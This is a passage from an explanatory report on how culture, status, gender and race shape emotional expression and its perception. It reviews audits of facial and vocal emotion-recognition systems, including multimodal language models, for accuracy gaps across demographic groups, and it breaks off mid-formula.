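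In Fridlund's experiments, people smiled more when a friend was in another room but did not report feeling happier. This supports his view that smiles are directed at someone, but other researchers have found that feelings also affect smiling. Hess, Banse and Kappas (1995) varied how funny a film was and whether people watched it with a friend or a stranger. Both factors affected how much people smiled, and friends and strangers had different effects. A smile can therefore be partly a response to the film and partly a message to a companion.

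Company can affect men and women differently. In *Anger and Social Appraisal* (2005), Evers, Fischer and colleagues provoked people and then let them choose how much hot sauce the offender would have to eat. Men and women reported being equally angry. When they expected to meet the offender, the women chose less hot sauce than the men, but when they didn't expect a meeting there was no such difference. The prospect of facing the other person seems to have restrained the women. The experiment didn't measure facial expressions, but it separates feeling anger from showing it more clearly than most studies of faces do.

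Culture can also change the effect of company. Gallant and colleagues report that when the Chinese and Dutch boys teamed up to play a computer game, only the Chinese boys' smiles became more intense, whether or not their cheeks rose.

The Chinese boys may have learned to share pleasure with a partner, which would be a display rule, or they may have enjoyed the game more in company. Their smiles alone aren't enough to tell which. The study had about 80 boys, spread over two countries and two ways of playing, so the finding needs repeating with girls and with more children. If it holds, correcting a system for nationality alone would not be enough, because the right correction would also depend on whether the child was playing alone.

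### Smiling as part of the job

Some jobs require people to show particular feelings. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983), which drew on research with American flight attendants and bill collectors. Airlines expected attendants to be warm even to rude passengers, while bill collectors had to sound suspicious or stern so that debtors would pay.

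Hochschild distinguished two ways of meeting such demands. In surface acting, workers change their expression but not their feeling, as when a tired clerk forces a smile. In deep acting, they try to change the feeling too. A flight attendant might imagine that an abusive passenger is afraid of flying, so that she feels sympathy instead of anger. Her kind expression then matches her feeling, even though her employer required it.

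The distinction limits what an employer can learn from recording its staff. A clerk's smile shows that she is doing what the job demands, but she may be feeling irritation, boredom or real goodwill. Scoring smiles makes them even less informative if it encourages staff to smile more for the camera. Hochschild's original evidence came from the United States, and people in other countries may expect less cheerfulness from service staff.

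Emotional labour also complicates comparisons between men and women. If women in a data set are more likely than men to work in jobs that require smiling, the software may treat an occupational difference as a gender difference. This is a realistic concern because LaFrance and colleagues found that the gender gap in smiling depends on rules and roles.

### Anger and status in the United States and Japan

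Jobs also differ in rank, which affects who can openly show anger. Park, Kitayama and colleagues (2013), in *Social Status and Anger Expression*, proposed that anger has two functions, to vent frustration and to display authority. People with low status have more to be frustrated about, while people with high status have more authority to display. The researchers predicted that frustration would matter more in the United States, where personal goals are central to people's identity, and that authority would matter more in Japan, where open anger threatens relationships and is tolerated only from people with power.

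In surveys, 1,054 Americans and 1,027 residents of the Tokyo area, with an average age of about 55, rated how often they did eight things when angry, such as slamming doors or saying nasty things. Ratings ran from 1 (almost never) to 4 (almost always), so total scores could range from 8 to 32. Americans averaged 12.8 and Japanese respondents 12.2.

The surveys measured subjective status by asking people to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder to show where they stood in their community, and objective status by combining education and occupation. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.20 in the United States and 0.23 in Japan). The table gives the change in the anger score for each additional rung of subjective status or unit of objective status, holding the other measure constant.

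| Kind of status | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective, per rung of the ladder | −0.22 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Objective, per standardised unit | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.64 |

Americans who rated their own social status lower reported expressing more anger, while in Japan it was people with more education and better jobs who reported expressing more. The link between status and anger expression still differed between the countries after the researchers controlled for age, gender and four personality traits, and, in a separate analysis, for people's habit of hiding their emotions.

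The reversal that Park and colleagues describe combines results from two different measures of status. Lower status on the ladder went with more anger expression in the United States, but ladder status made next to no difference in Japan. When status was measured by education and occupation, higher status went with more anger expression in Japan, with next to no effect in the United States. Neither measure shows a reversal by itself, so "low-status Americans and high-status Japanese express more anger" is too simple a summary. The researchers had predicted this split, arguing that Americans care more about their own assessment of where they stand and Japanese people more about the standing that others recognise. That makes the result more convincing than if they had explained it only afterwards.

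The researchers then tested whether frustration and authority could explain the links. Among Americans, each rung up the ladder went with 0.14 points less frustration on a five-point scale, and each point of frustration went with 0.92 points more anger expression. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.13 per rung. When the researchers controlled for frustration, the link between status and anger shrank from −0.18 to −0.06 and was no longer significant.

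In Japan the corresponding factor was how much say people had over decisions at work. Among the 728 respondents in this analysis, people with higher objective status tended to have more say, and people with more say tended to report expressing more anger. Accounting for say in decisions reduced the association between status and anger expression from 0.33 to 0.16. Frustration predicted reported anger expression about as strongly in Japan as in the United States, but in Japan it didn't vary with objective status. The two countries therefore differed in how frustration and authority were related to status.

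These associations are small. The correlation between ladder position and anger expression was −0.10 for Americans, so status accounted for about 1% of the variation. For Japanese respondents, the correlation with objective status was 0.15, so it accounted for about 2%. Adjusting an anger score for a person's rank would therefore correct for very little.

The study also relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour and didn't record whom they were angry with. A Tokyo executive who shouts at subordinates may be meek with a client. The American sample included only people willing to attend an overnight health assessment, and the Japanese sample came from a single metropolitan area. A survey at one point in time can't show that status causes anger. Park and colleagues cite experiments in which Americans with higher status expressed more anger than those with lower status when the situation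 was equally frustrating for both. So Americans also use anger to assert authority in some settings.

Shinobu Kitayama, who co-wrote the study, illustrates the idea of anger as a privilege with an incident on Korean Air. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Expressing Anger Linked with Better Health in Some Cultures*, the chairman's daughter, then a vice president, became enraged at how a flight attendant had served her macadamia nuts and ordered the plane back to the gate. An American executive might have behaved as badly, and the incident comes from neither of the countries surveyed.

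*Anger Expression and Health* (Park and Kitayama, 2018) reviews follow-up work on the same two surveys. Greater anger expression went with worse markers of inflammation and cardiovascular risk among Americans, but with better ones among Japanese respondents. This fits the idea that expressing anger tends to accompany hardship in the United States and privilege in Japan. The data came from the same people, so this is not an independent replication.

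*Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank* (2023) reports that Japanese people are less likely than Americans to agree that having power means one can display any emotion one wants. This seems to conflict with the idea that expressing anger is a privilege of power in Japan. Powerful people there may express anger more often even though others don't think they should, or the privilege may apply to anger but not to emotions in general.

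### Power, class and smiling

*Nonverbal Behavior and the Vertical Dimension of Social Relations* (Hall, Coats and LeBeau, 2005) pooled studies of power, dominance and status and found no overall relation between a person's standing and how much that person smiled, contrary to the common assumption that subordinates smile more to please those above them. Results varied a great deal from study to study. The differences people expected between the behaviour of powerful and less powerful people were generally larger than the actual differences. An earlier meta-analysis also found no significant link between power and the size of the gender gap in smiling, which counts against the theory that women smile more because they have less power.

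Power may instead change how well a smile reflects a feeling. For *License or Obligation to Smile* (1998), Marvin Hecht and Marianne LaFrance put pairs of people into roles with equal or unequal power. People with high or equal power smiled more when they felt more positive, but smiling had no clear relation to feeling among people with low power, who seem to have smiled because they thought they should. If this holds outside the laboratory, a smile is weaker evidence of a trainee's mood than of a manager's, even when both smile equally often.

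Evidence on social class is thinner. For *Signs of Socioeconomic Status* (2009), Michael Kraus and Dacher Keltner filmed pairs of American students getting to know each other. Students from poorer families nodded and laughed more, while those from richer families more often doodled or groomed themselves. Observers who watched a minute of video could guess the students' backgrounds better than chance. The students all attended university, so the study can't represent the full range of classes in the United States, let alone elsewhere.

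Among leaders, culture seems to matter more than rank. *Leaders' Smiles Reflect Cultural Differences in Ideal Affect* (Tsai et al., 2016) compared official photographs of politicians, chief executives and university presidents. American leaders had more excited smiles than Chinese and Taiwanese ones, whether or not they had won their elections or held a higher position. The paper also compared 3,372 legislators from ten countries and found more excited smiles in countries where students had said they valued excitement more. Official portraits are posed, so they show how leaders want to look rather than how they felt.

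### What observers see in the same face

Experimenters can study the perceiver's influence separately from the expresser's by keeping the expression constant and changing who seems to be making it. In 1976, John and Sandra Condry showed adults a film of a baby reacting to a jack-in-the-box. Adults tended to see anger if they thought the baby was a boy and fear if they thought it was a girl. The wider claim that a baby's gender label changes what adults see has not held up well. A 1989 review by Marilyn Stern and Katherine Karraker found that such labels did not consistently affect adults' reactions.

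Findings with adult faces are clearer. In *The Gender Stereotyping of Emotions*, Plant, Hyde and colleagues (2000) showed participants faces that blended anger with sadness. Participants saw more sadness in the women's faces and more anger in the men's. They saw some sadness even when the women posed only anger.

Americans tend to assume that an angry person has higher status than a sad one, but Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann found in *Can an Angry Woman Get Ahead?* (2008) that angry professional women lost status in viewers' eyes, while angry professional men gained it. The women lost status whether they were trainees or chief executives. Viewers attributed the women's anger to their character and the men's to circumstances. The bias disappeared when viewers heard an outside reason for the anger.

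Race can affect these judgements too. For *Facing Prejudice* (2003), Kurt Hugenberg and Galen Bodenhausen showed white Americans computer-generated faces that changed gradually from hostile to happy, and asked them to indicate when the hostility had gone. Participants also took a test of implicit prejudice, which measures how quickly people pair Black or white faces with good and bad words. Those with higher scores saw hostility last longer on Black faces than on white ones. In a second experiment, the faces became hostile instead, and participants with higher scores saw the hostility appear sooner on Black faces. Participants' stated racial attitudes did not predict the effect.

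Because the faces were computer-generated, the researchers could closely match the expressions on the Black and white faces, so the difference must have come mainly from the viewers. But each experiment had only a few dozen participants, and the effect depended on their implicit prejudice, so the experiments do not show that white Americans in general see more anger in Black faces.

Amy Halberstadt and colleagues came closer to everyday judgements by studying trainee teachers. In a small study published in 2018, trainees mistook other emotions for anger more often in Black adults' faces than in white adults'. In *Racialized Emotion Recognition Accuracy and Anger Bias of Children's Faces* (2022), the team showed 178 trainees 72 expressions of six emotions, divided equally between Black and white children and between girls and boys. Trainees wrongly saw anger more often in Black children than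 in white children, for both girls and boys.

In this study, trainees with more racial bias, whether implicit or explicit, were no more likely than others to misread Black children as angry, but they were less likely to misread white children that way. More prejudiced trainees therefore seem to have given white children the benefit of the doubt, which differs from the pattern Hugenberg and Bodenhausen found. The study used only 18 expressions from each combination of race and gender, so the particular children chosen could also have influenced the result. Matched computer-generated faces avoid this problem.

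Both lines of research were done in the United States with mostly white perceivers, and stereotypes there link Black people with aggression. Observers elsewhere may have different stereotypes about different minorities. When annotators share such a bias, their agreement makes a label look reliable even if it is wrong.

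## How accurately do systems read faces from different groups?

Researchers check whether software misreads some groups more often than others by running it on photographs of people from each group and comparing the results. Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), an early audit of this kind, used official portraits of professional basketball players. The players are similar in age, sex, fitness and clothing, and they all look at the camera, so race is one of the few obvious differences between them.

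Rhue ran 400 portraits of players from the 2016–17 season through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. In an article for The Conversation, Rhue reports that Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players on average, and that Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous.

Two of the players, Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward, had almost the same smile score from Face++, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100. But Face++ scored Hayward, who is white, as 59.7% happy and 0.13% angry, and Collison, who is Black, as 39.2% happy and 27% angry. Microsoft's service scored both men above 90% for happiness, but it also gave Collison a small score for contempt and Hayward zero.

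Face++ gave portraits of Black players higher anger scores than portraits of white players with similar smiles, however broad the smiles were. Microsoft's service gave Black players higher contempt scores when their expressions were ambiguous, but this gap disappeared as smiles widened.

The portraits had no reference labels, so Rhue measured a difference in scores, not an error rate. Players with equal smiles could have held their brows differently, so a 27% anger score for a smiling man may not be a mistake, even though it looks like one. Studio lighting may also have hidden more detail in darker faces, or the services may have learned from annotators who saw anger in Black faces, as the trainee teachers in the previous section did. An outsider who sees only the scores can't tell which of these happened.

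The results also depend on the vendor. In *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency* (2024), Rhue gave two sets of photographs to three commercial services and found their scores highly inconsistent. People who saw a service's scores before labelling the same faces tended to rely on them, though less when the emotion was easy to recognise. Telling them how fair the service was did not make them disregard its scores where it performed worst. Labels from annotators who have seen a system's output are therefore a poor check on that system.

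### Western and East Asian photographs

In a later audit with reference labels, *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) tested FaceReader, the commercial program from Noldus, and DeepFace, a free package. They used two collections of white European faces and two of Taiwanese faces. Everyone photographed had posed an emotion on request against a plain background. The researchers kept a photograph only if at least 90% of human raters agreed on the emotion, which left too few fearful and disgusted faces to analyse. The table shows the share of happy, sad, angry and surprised faces that each program labelled correctly.

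| Program | Western | East Asian, all ages | East Asian, younger adults | East Asian, older adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceReader | 99.6% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 77.3% |
| DeepFace | 87.1% | 76.5% | 79.9% | 61.0% |

Both programs did about 11 percentage points worse on the East Asian photographs. Some of that gap comes from age, because only the East Asian collections included older adults. Among younger adults, the gap was 7 to 8 points.

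FaceReader made most of its errors on negative emotions. Across all four collections, it correctly labelled 96.2% of happy and surprised faces but only 82.1% of sad and angry ones. Judging from its accuracy rates, it made about one error on the 241 Western photographs and about 51 on the 465 East Asian ones, so almost all its errors on sad and angry faces were on East Asian faces. This gap remained even though the researchers analysed the East Asian photographs with the version of FaceReader that Noldus supplies for East Asian faces.

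The exception was happiness, for which Li, Yeh and Huang consider the programs' scores accurate enough to compare across the two groups. But happiness was the only clearly pleasant emotion, as in many forced-choice studies, so the result doesn't show that the programs could tell contentment from politeness in either group.

The researchers attribute the gap to training data with too few East Asian faces, an explanation that experiments with racially balanced training data can test. They argue against facial structure as the cause. White faces tend to have more sharply cut features than East Asian faces, and men's faces tend to have more sharply cut features than women's, yet both programs were equally accurate for men and women. This is indirect evidence at best, since the programs had presumably been trained on plenty of faces of both sexes.

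The photographs could also differ in how clearly they show emotion. Raters had chosen an emotion for each face in the European collections, but for the Taiwanese ones they had rated the intensity of every emotion, and the researchers took the highest-rated emotion as the answer. One Taiwanese collection had only four sets of averaged ratings, so "90% agreement" is a different standard there.

In *Own Race Eye-Gaze Bias for All Emotional Faces*, 89 Asian participants recognised neutral, happy, disgusted and fearful expressions more accurately in white faces than in Asian ones. For fear, the difference was between 12 and 19 points. They did better on Asian faces only for sadness. If people find photographs of their own group harder to read, a program's lower score on those photographs may partly reflect how the expressions were posed or photographed.

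### One model, different photographs

Changing the collection of photographs can lower a system's accuracy by far more than 11 points. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained three leading models on each of three large collections of photographs from the internet (AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW), then tested each trained model on all three collections. The table gives the accuracy of the best model, POSTER++.

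| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

On each collection, the version of POSTER++ trained on that collection did best, and the same was true of the other two models. The version trained on RAF-DB scored 92% on RAF-DB but got about half the faces right in the other collections. RAF-DB also seems to be easier than the others, since versions trained on AffectNet or ExpW scored higher on it than on their own collection.

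Jamróz and colleagues did not break the results down by race, but their findings are relevant to any comparison by race. The three collections differ in image size and annotation conventions. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025) trained a network to identify which of four collections a photograph came from. The network usually succeeded for three of the four, and the researchers think it relied on cues such as resolution, cropping, lighting and background.

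When an audit takes its white faces from one collection and its East Asian faces from another, a difference in accuracy could come from the group or from the collection. Li, Yeh and Huang reduced this problem by using studio photographs, which resemble one another more than internet pictures do, but the collections still came from different laboratories, with different cameras and performers. If one team photographed both groups in the same room, much of the doubt would be removed.

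### Smiling faces labelled angry or sad

In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) tested every group on a single collection, FairFace, which has 108,000 photographs. FairFace's annotators had sorted the people by apparent race into seven groups of similar size.

They first examined the training data. AffectNet and RAF-DB supposedly contain faces "in the wild", meaning outside the laboratory, but many of the people in them are posing. Khan and Stinson drew 761 images, with equal numbers for each emotion label, and looked for four signs of posing:

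- a smile with parted lips (AU12 and AU25) but no raised cheeks (AU6)
- a recognisable actor in a film or television scene
- a plain, single-colour background
- a person who looks straight at the camera under strong artificial light

By these rules, 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample were posed. These percentages are rough because happy faces dominate both collections, so the share of posed faces in the full data could differ from the share in a balanced sample. The smile rule is also doubtful. People in Chentsova-Dutton and Tsai's experiment smiled with only their lips while reliving happy events, and the rule could count such smiles as posed.

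Even so, a dataset with a large share of actors and stock-photo models is a problem for a system meant for an airline desk. Posing also affects comparisons between groups, because posed expressions seem to differ more across cultures than spontaneous ones.

For the second part, Khan and Stinson ran two leading models, one trained on each collection, on FairFace. FairFace has no emotion labels, so they couldn't calculate accuracy. Instead, they sampled up to 50 photographs for each combination of apparent race and predicted emotion, 2,650 in all, and checked whether the person was smiling or had a neutral face. The table covers the photographs that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous. The last column is the sum of the first two.

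| Apparent race | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

For people who looked Middle Eastern, 51.4% of the negative labels went to neutral faces. Neither this group nor Latinos differed significantly from white people in the share that went to smiling faces, but all the other differences from white faces were significant.

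The models did badly for every group. Among the people they labelled with a negative emotion, more than half of those who were white and almost nine in ten of those who looked Indian were smiling or neutral.

The group differences that Khan and Stinson describe as higher error rates are differences in the share of negative labels given to smiling people, which also depends on how many people in each group were smiling. Suppose a model wrongly gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces and correctly gives one to 80% of unhappy faces in every racial group. In one group's 1,000 photographs, 800 people are smiling and 200 look unhappy. The model gives 200 negative labels, 40 of them (20%) to smiling people. In another group's 1,000 photographs, 900 people are smiling and 100 look unhappy. The model gives 125 negative labels, 45 of them (36%) to smiling people. These shares differ by about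 as much as the real ones, although the model's error rates are the same for both groups.

To rule this out, someone would have to report what share of all the smiling people in each FairFace group received a negative label. Until then, the audit is good evidence that these two models often label people as angry or sad when they are not, and weaker evidence that they do so more often for some groups.

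A real difference is still plausible. The discrepancy was greater for people with darker skin, and only 4% of the sampled training images showed people with the darkest skin tones. That was too few to check whether annotators had labelled these faces more negatively.

Hosseini and colleagues provide a partial check for racial bias in the training labels. They pooled four collections of photographs, AffectNet, RAF-DB, ExpW and Fer2013, and found that 59% of the faces were white, 8% Black and 2% Indian. Their figures imply that annotators labelled about 8% of the white faces and 7% of the Black faces as angry, so they didn't label Black faces as angry more often. The labels could still be biased if the Black people in the photographs looked angry less often than the white people did.

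### Gender and age

The labels differ much more by gender. In the same pooled data, annotators labelled roughly 11% of men's faces and 4% of women's as angry, and 35% of men's and 53% of women's as happy. Women smile more than men on average, and observers tend to see anger more readily in men, so the labels probably combine a real difference with a stereotype. A model trained on them could learn to treat a masculine face as a sign of anger.

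Hosseini and colleagues trained seven models on the pooled data and compared their errors by race, gender and age. Researchers have several definitions of fairness for such comparisons, and the choice matters. Write *Y* for the reference label and *Ŷ* for the model's answer. Demographic parity requires that

p(*Ŷ* = happy | woman) = p(*Ŷ* = happy | man),

so that the model calls women and men happy equally often. Equalised odds requires equal rates only among faces with the same reference label:

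p(*Ŷ* = happy | *Y*, woman) = p(*Ŷ* = happy | *Y*, man).

If women in the photographs really do smile more, a perfect model would fail the first test and pass the second. *Faces of Fairness* averages both tests with two other measures to get its overall bias score, so part of that score may reflect real differences in how people behave rather than errors by the model.

Measured by equalised odds alone, the average gap across seven expressions was 5.4 to 6.9 points for race, 4.0 to 4.8 for gender and about 2 for age, depending on the model. The largest race gaps were for neutral faces and the largest gender gaps for happy ones, at 10 to 13 points in every model. ViT, the most accurate of the five general-purpose models, also had the largest gaps by this measure. These figures show the size of a gap but not which group is disadvantaged.

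The labels for each person's race, gender and age also came from software, DeepFace, which Li, Yeh and Huang found less accurate on East Asian expressions. The researchers argue that its mistakes would affect all groups equally, but that seems unlikely. If DeepFace mislabeled some scowling women as men, for example, the data would exaggerate how angry men look.

The small age gap is not reassuring either, because DeepFace estimated that only 1% of the people were over 54. In the Taiwanese collections, which had a larger share of older faces, FaceReader scored 14.5 points lower on older faces than on younger ones, and DeepFace scored 18.9 points lower. Wrinkles and folds may resemble a frown or a lowered brow. Many of the younger faces also belonged to professional performers, while most of the older ones came from a collection of ordinary adults, who may pose less clearly. But human raters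 had agreed on the emotion in all of these photographs, so the older people's expressions can't have been very unclear.

Studies disagree on whether accuracy differs by gender. FaceReader and DeepFace were equally accurate for men and women on clear studio photographs. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) tested how newer models rate the intensity of emotions in video, and found systematic, though sometimes modest, differences between male and female speakers. All the models did comparatively poorly on recordings of real parliamentary speeches. These recordings are closer to everyday use than studio portraits, but the models' poor overall performance on them makes estimates of any gender gap less stable.

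### Multimodal language models

The models behind current chatbots accept images and will name an emotion on request, so a developer no longer needs a specialised system. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on 11,072 photographs from four existing collections. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the reference label 61.55% of the time. GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o each scored only 23%, mostly because they answered "neutral" when a picture was blurry.

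GPT-4o did far better on sharp, posed photographs. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports a score of 86% on one such collection. So the same model can seem nearly useless or about as good as a person, depending largely on the pictures. Picture quality also affects fairness. If an airport camera takes darker or blurrier pictures of some passengers, a model that labels unclear faces "neutral" will miss more of their emotions, even if it reads good photographs of every group equally well.

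*From Bias to Balance* (Chhua, Hathalia and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro read the expressions of people of different races, using three collections of posed faces. The overall figures are hard to interpret because the groups showed different mixes of emotions. In one collection, every Asian and Hispanic face was neutral, which is the easiest expression for these models to recognize. The table shows the published accuracy beside an average that weights the seven expressions equally, calculated from the paper's figures for each expression.

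| Group | GPT-4o, published | GPT-4o, equal weights | Gemini 1.5 Pro, published | Gemini 1.5 Pro, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 76% | 64% | 78% | 65% |
| Black | 81% | 75% | 80% | 73% |
| Hispanic | 85% | 78% | 83% | 76% |
| White | 77% | 69% | 74% | 63% |

Neither calculation shows an advantage for white faces. With equal weights, both models were least accurate on Asian and white faces. GPT-4o recognised fear in only 16% of fearful Asian faces, compared with 45% of white and 58% of Black faces, and both models recognised anger least well in Asian faces. FaceReader similarly had trouble recognising negative emotions in Taiwanese faces.

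The higher accuracy for Black faces doesn't contradict Rhue's findings. GPT-4o recognised 78% of angry Black faces and 68% of angry white ones. This could be because it reads Black faces better or because it is more likely to label Black faces angry regardless of expression. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how often it wrongly labels Black and white faces angry, but Chhua and colleagues report such mistakes only selectively. For instance, in one collection GPT-4o mistook anger for disgust 2.1 times as often in Black women as in white women.

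In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4o and 400 people photographs of only the eye region and asked them to pick which of four words described what the person was thinking or feeling. GPT-4o outscored the people on upright pictures but did worse than them on upside-down ones, where its accuracy fell below chance. It was also more accurate on white faces than on others, while the people showed no significant difference. Unclear photographs would probably have lowered the people's scores too, so this gap is better evidence of a weakness in the model than its scores alone would be. The test was published after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

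GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern on a different set of eye tests, according to a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI. It scored 83.3% on a white version, 94.4% on a Black version and 86.1% on a Korean version. If each version has 36 photographs, as the original test does, the largest gap is four photographs. Together, the two results don't support a firm conclusion about GPT-4o in either direction.

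Tae, Park and Choi (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?*, compared ratings by 1,000 people and five models on 1,440 computer-generated images, balanced across Black, white and Korean faces. Generated images make it easier to keep lighting and sharpness similar across groups, but the image generator may reproduce stereotypes about how a Korean or a Black person looks when angry. There is also no real person whose feelings could settle a disagreement between ratings. The five models, which include GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the best now available.

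Models can also rely on shortcuts that favour some styles of expression. *Reading Smiles* (2025) examines one of them, visible teeth. A model that treats teeth as the mark of happiness would underrate a closed-mouth smile. It would make this error more often with people from places where official portraits show calm smiles, such as China and Taiwan, than with Americans. In an audit, the error would look like racial bias, although skin colour and facial structure did not cause it.

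Tests of newer models are small or cover other tasks. In 2026, the analyst firm AIMultiple tested a dozen models on 70 images, a sample far too small to divide by ethnicity. Scores ranged from 51% to 67%, with no reliable difference between any two models. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) compared four models by age, gender and skin tone, among other things, and found smaller gaps for images and video than for audio. The tasks included verifying identity and recognising activities, but not recognising emotions. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares ethnic groups and genders on face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A model could verify faces equally well across groups and still mistake concentration for anger more often in one of them.

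## How well does emotion in the voice cross languages?

When the traveller phones the airline, the company can record her voice but not her face. Apart from her words, a listener or a system can judge her mood from four main cues: pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate; loudness; tempo; and voice quality, meaning how breathy, tense or rough a voice sounds. Angry speech tends to be high-pitched and loud, and sad speech tends to be slow and quiet.

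### Cues with more than one meaning

Each of these cues also carries information unrelated to emotion. Mandarin uses pitch to tell words apart, so *mā* (high, level pitch) means "mother" and *mǎ* (dipping pitch) means "horse". Accents differ in rhythm and melody, and older voices are often rougher than young ones. Some people speak softly to be polite, which a system could mistake for sadness.

The speaker's sex has a particularly large effect on pitch. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (Geng, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured emotional recordings in Chinese, German and English. On average, angry speech was 4.8 semitones higher than neutral speech, and happy speech was 4.6 semitones higher. Emotion accounted for only 8% of the variation in average pitch, while language and sex accounted for 86% of the remaining variation. The German recordings all came from one male actor, so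 the study can't fully separate the effects of language and sex.

The distance in semitones between two pitches, *f*₁ and *f*₂, is

12 × log₂(*f*₂ / *f*₁).

If a man usually speaks at 120 hertz and anger raises his pitch by 4.8 semitones, he reaches about 158 hertz. A calm woman might speak at 200 hertz, so a system that treated high pitch as a sign of anger would rate her as angrier than him. Comparing each caller's pitch with their usual pitch would avoid this mistake, but an airline rarely has a recording of a stranger's usual voice.

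People also change their pitch to influence others. *Vocal communication across cultures* reports that listeners associate lower voices with dominance and strength. Speakers from Canada, Cuba and Poland all lowered their pitch when researchers asked them to sound bigger. An angry caller who wants to sound authoritative may also lower their pitch, moving it away from the high pitch that a system uses to detect anger.

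### What listeners can hear

*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) combined 37 studies with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised a wide variety of positive and negative emotions in voices from other cultures better than chance, but they did better with voices from their own. Accuracy fell, and this in-group advantage grew, as the speaker's and listener's cultures differed more in their values.

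An experiment in Montreal shows the size of this advantage. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, played emotional recordings in English, Mandarin and Hindi to 24 Canadians and 23 people from mainland China. The sentences were nonsense, such as "I nestered the flugs", so listeners had to judge the emotion from the voice. They chose among anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral.

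Someone who answers "angry" to everything will get every angry recording right. To correct for such habits, Zhang and Pell used a score called *Hu*. For anger, it is

(share of angry recordings called angry) × (share of "angry" answers that are right).

A perfect listener scores 1. Random guessing in this experiment would score about 0.05 (0.20 × 0.25), because a guesser would call 20% of the angry recordings "angry", and 25% of all the guesser's "angry" answers would be right.

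| Listeners | English | Mandarin | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The average *Hu* scores across the three languages were 0.57 for the Canadians and 0.61 for the Chinese. The raw percentages of recordings identified correctly would be higher, because *Hu* also penalises wrong uses of each answer.

The Chinese and Canadian listeners both recognised emotion best in their native language, and did far better than chance in Hindi, which neither group knew. The low Hindi scores are partly due to the recordings, since native Hindi speakers had recognised the emotion in only 70% of them in an earlier test, compared with 85% for Mandarin and 90% for English. Most of the Chinese listeners spoke some English and had lived abroad for six months to two years, which may explain why they did better in English than the Canadians did in Mandarin.

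Mild happiness was the hardest emotion to recognise across Mandarin and English. Canadians scored 0.23 for it in Mandarin, and Chinese listeners scored 0.29 in English. This is a practical problem because callers probably sound mildly pleased more often than elated.

Zhang and Pell also asked listeners to rate how strongly each speaker expressed the emotion and how strongly the speaker felt it. They expected Canadian listeners to assume that speakers exaggerated and Chinese listeners to assume that speakers held back. Instead, both groups judged the feeling to be at least as strong as the expression, although they differed in how well they recognised the emotions.

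### Different sounds or less effort?

The in-group advantage for voices, like the one for faces, could come from emotion dialects or from listeners making less effort with outsiders. Some evidence for the effort explanation comes from faces. In one experiment, basketball players were better at reading faces when they believed the people shown also played basketball.

Sauter (2013), in *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage*, tested the two explanations. Thirty Dutch students heard Dutch, British and Namibian people express triumph, relief, amusement and sensual pleasure through laughs, sighs, cheers and similar sounds. They recognised the emotions better in the Dutch sounds than in the Namibian ones, and equally well in the Dutch and British sounds. When Sauter then asked where each person came from, the students couldn't tell, so they can't have been trying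 harder for their compatriots.

In the second experiment, 29 Dutch listeners heard one set of sounds they believed were Dutch and another they believed were foreign. Each set was actually half Dutch and half Namibian. Listeners recognised emotions better in the Dutch sounds, and their beliefs about where the sounds came from made no detectable difference.

Sauter tested only Dutch listeners, so the Namibian sounds could have been less clear. But Namibian listeners in earlier research recognised Namibian sounds better than British ones, which counts against that explanation. A more serious limit is that a laugh reveals much less about nationality than speech usually does, so a clerk's motivation may still matter when a caller has a foreign accent.

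A study in the United States also suggests that upbringing matters more than race. In *Cultural in-group advantage* (2009), Wickline, Bailey and Nowicki asked African American, European American, African and European students to judge emotion in African American and European American faces and voices. The students judged people of their own culture more accurately in some comparisons, and people of their own race more accurately in fewer.

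### How much speakers have in common

Listening tests don't show how far speakers use the same cues. In *Modelling individual and cross-cultural variation in the mapping of emotions*, van Rijn and Larrouy-Maestri investigated this using 3,252 minutes of speech from 432 people who had expressed known emotions, often as actors. They reduced each recording to seven measures, including loudness, voice quality and pitch variation.

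Their model gives each recording a score for each of six emotions. The score for emotion *e* is

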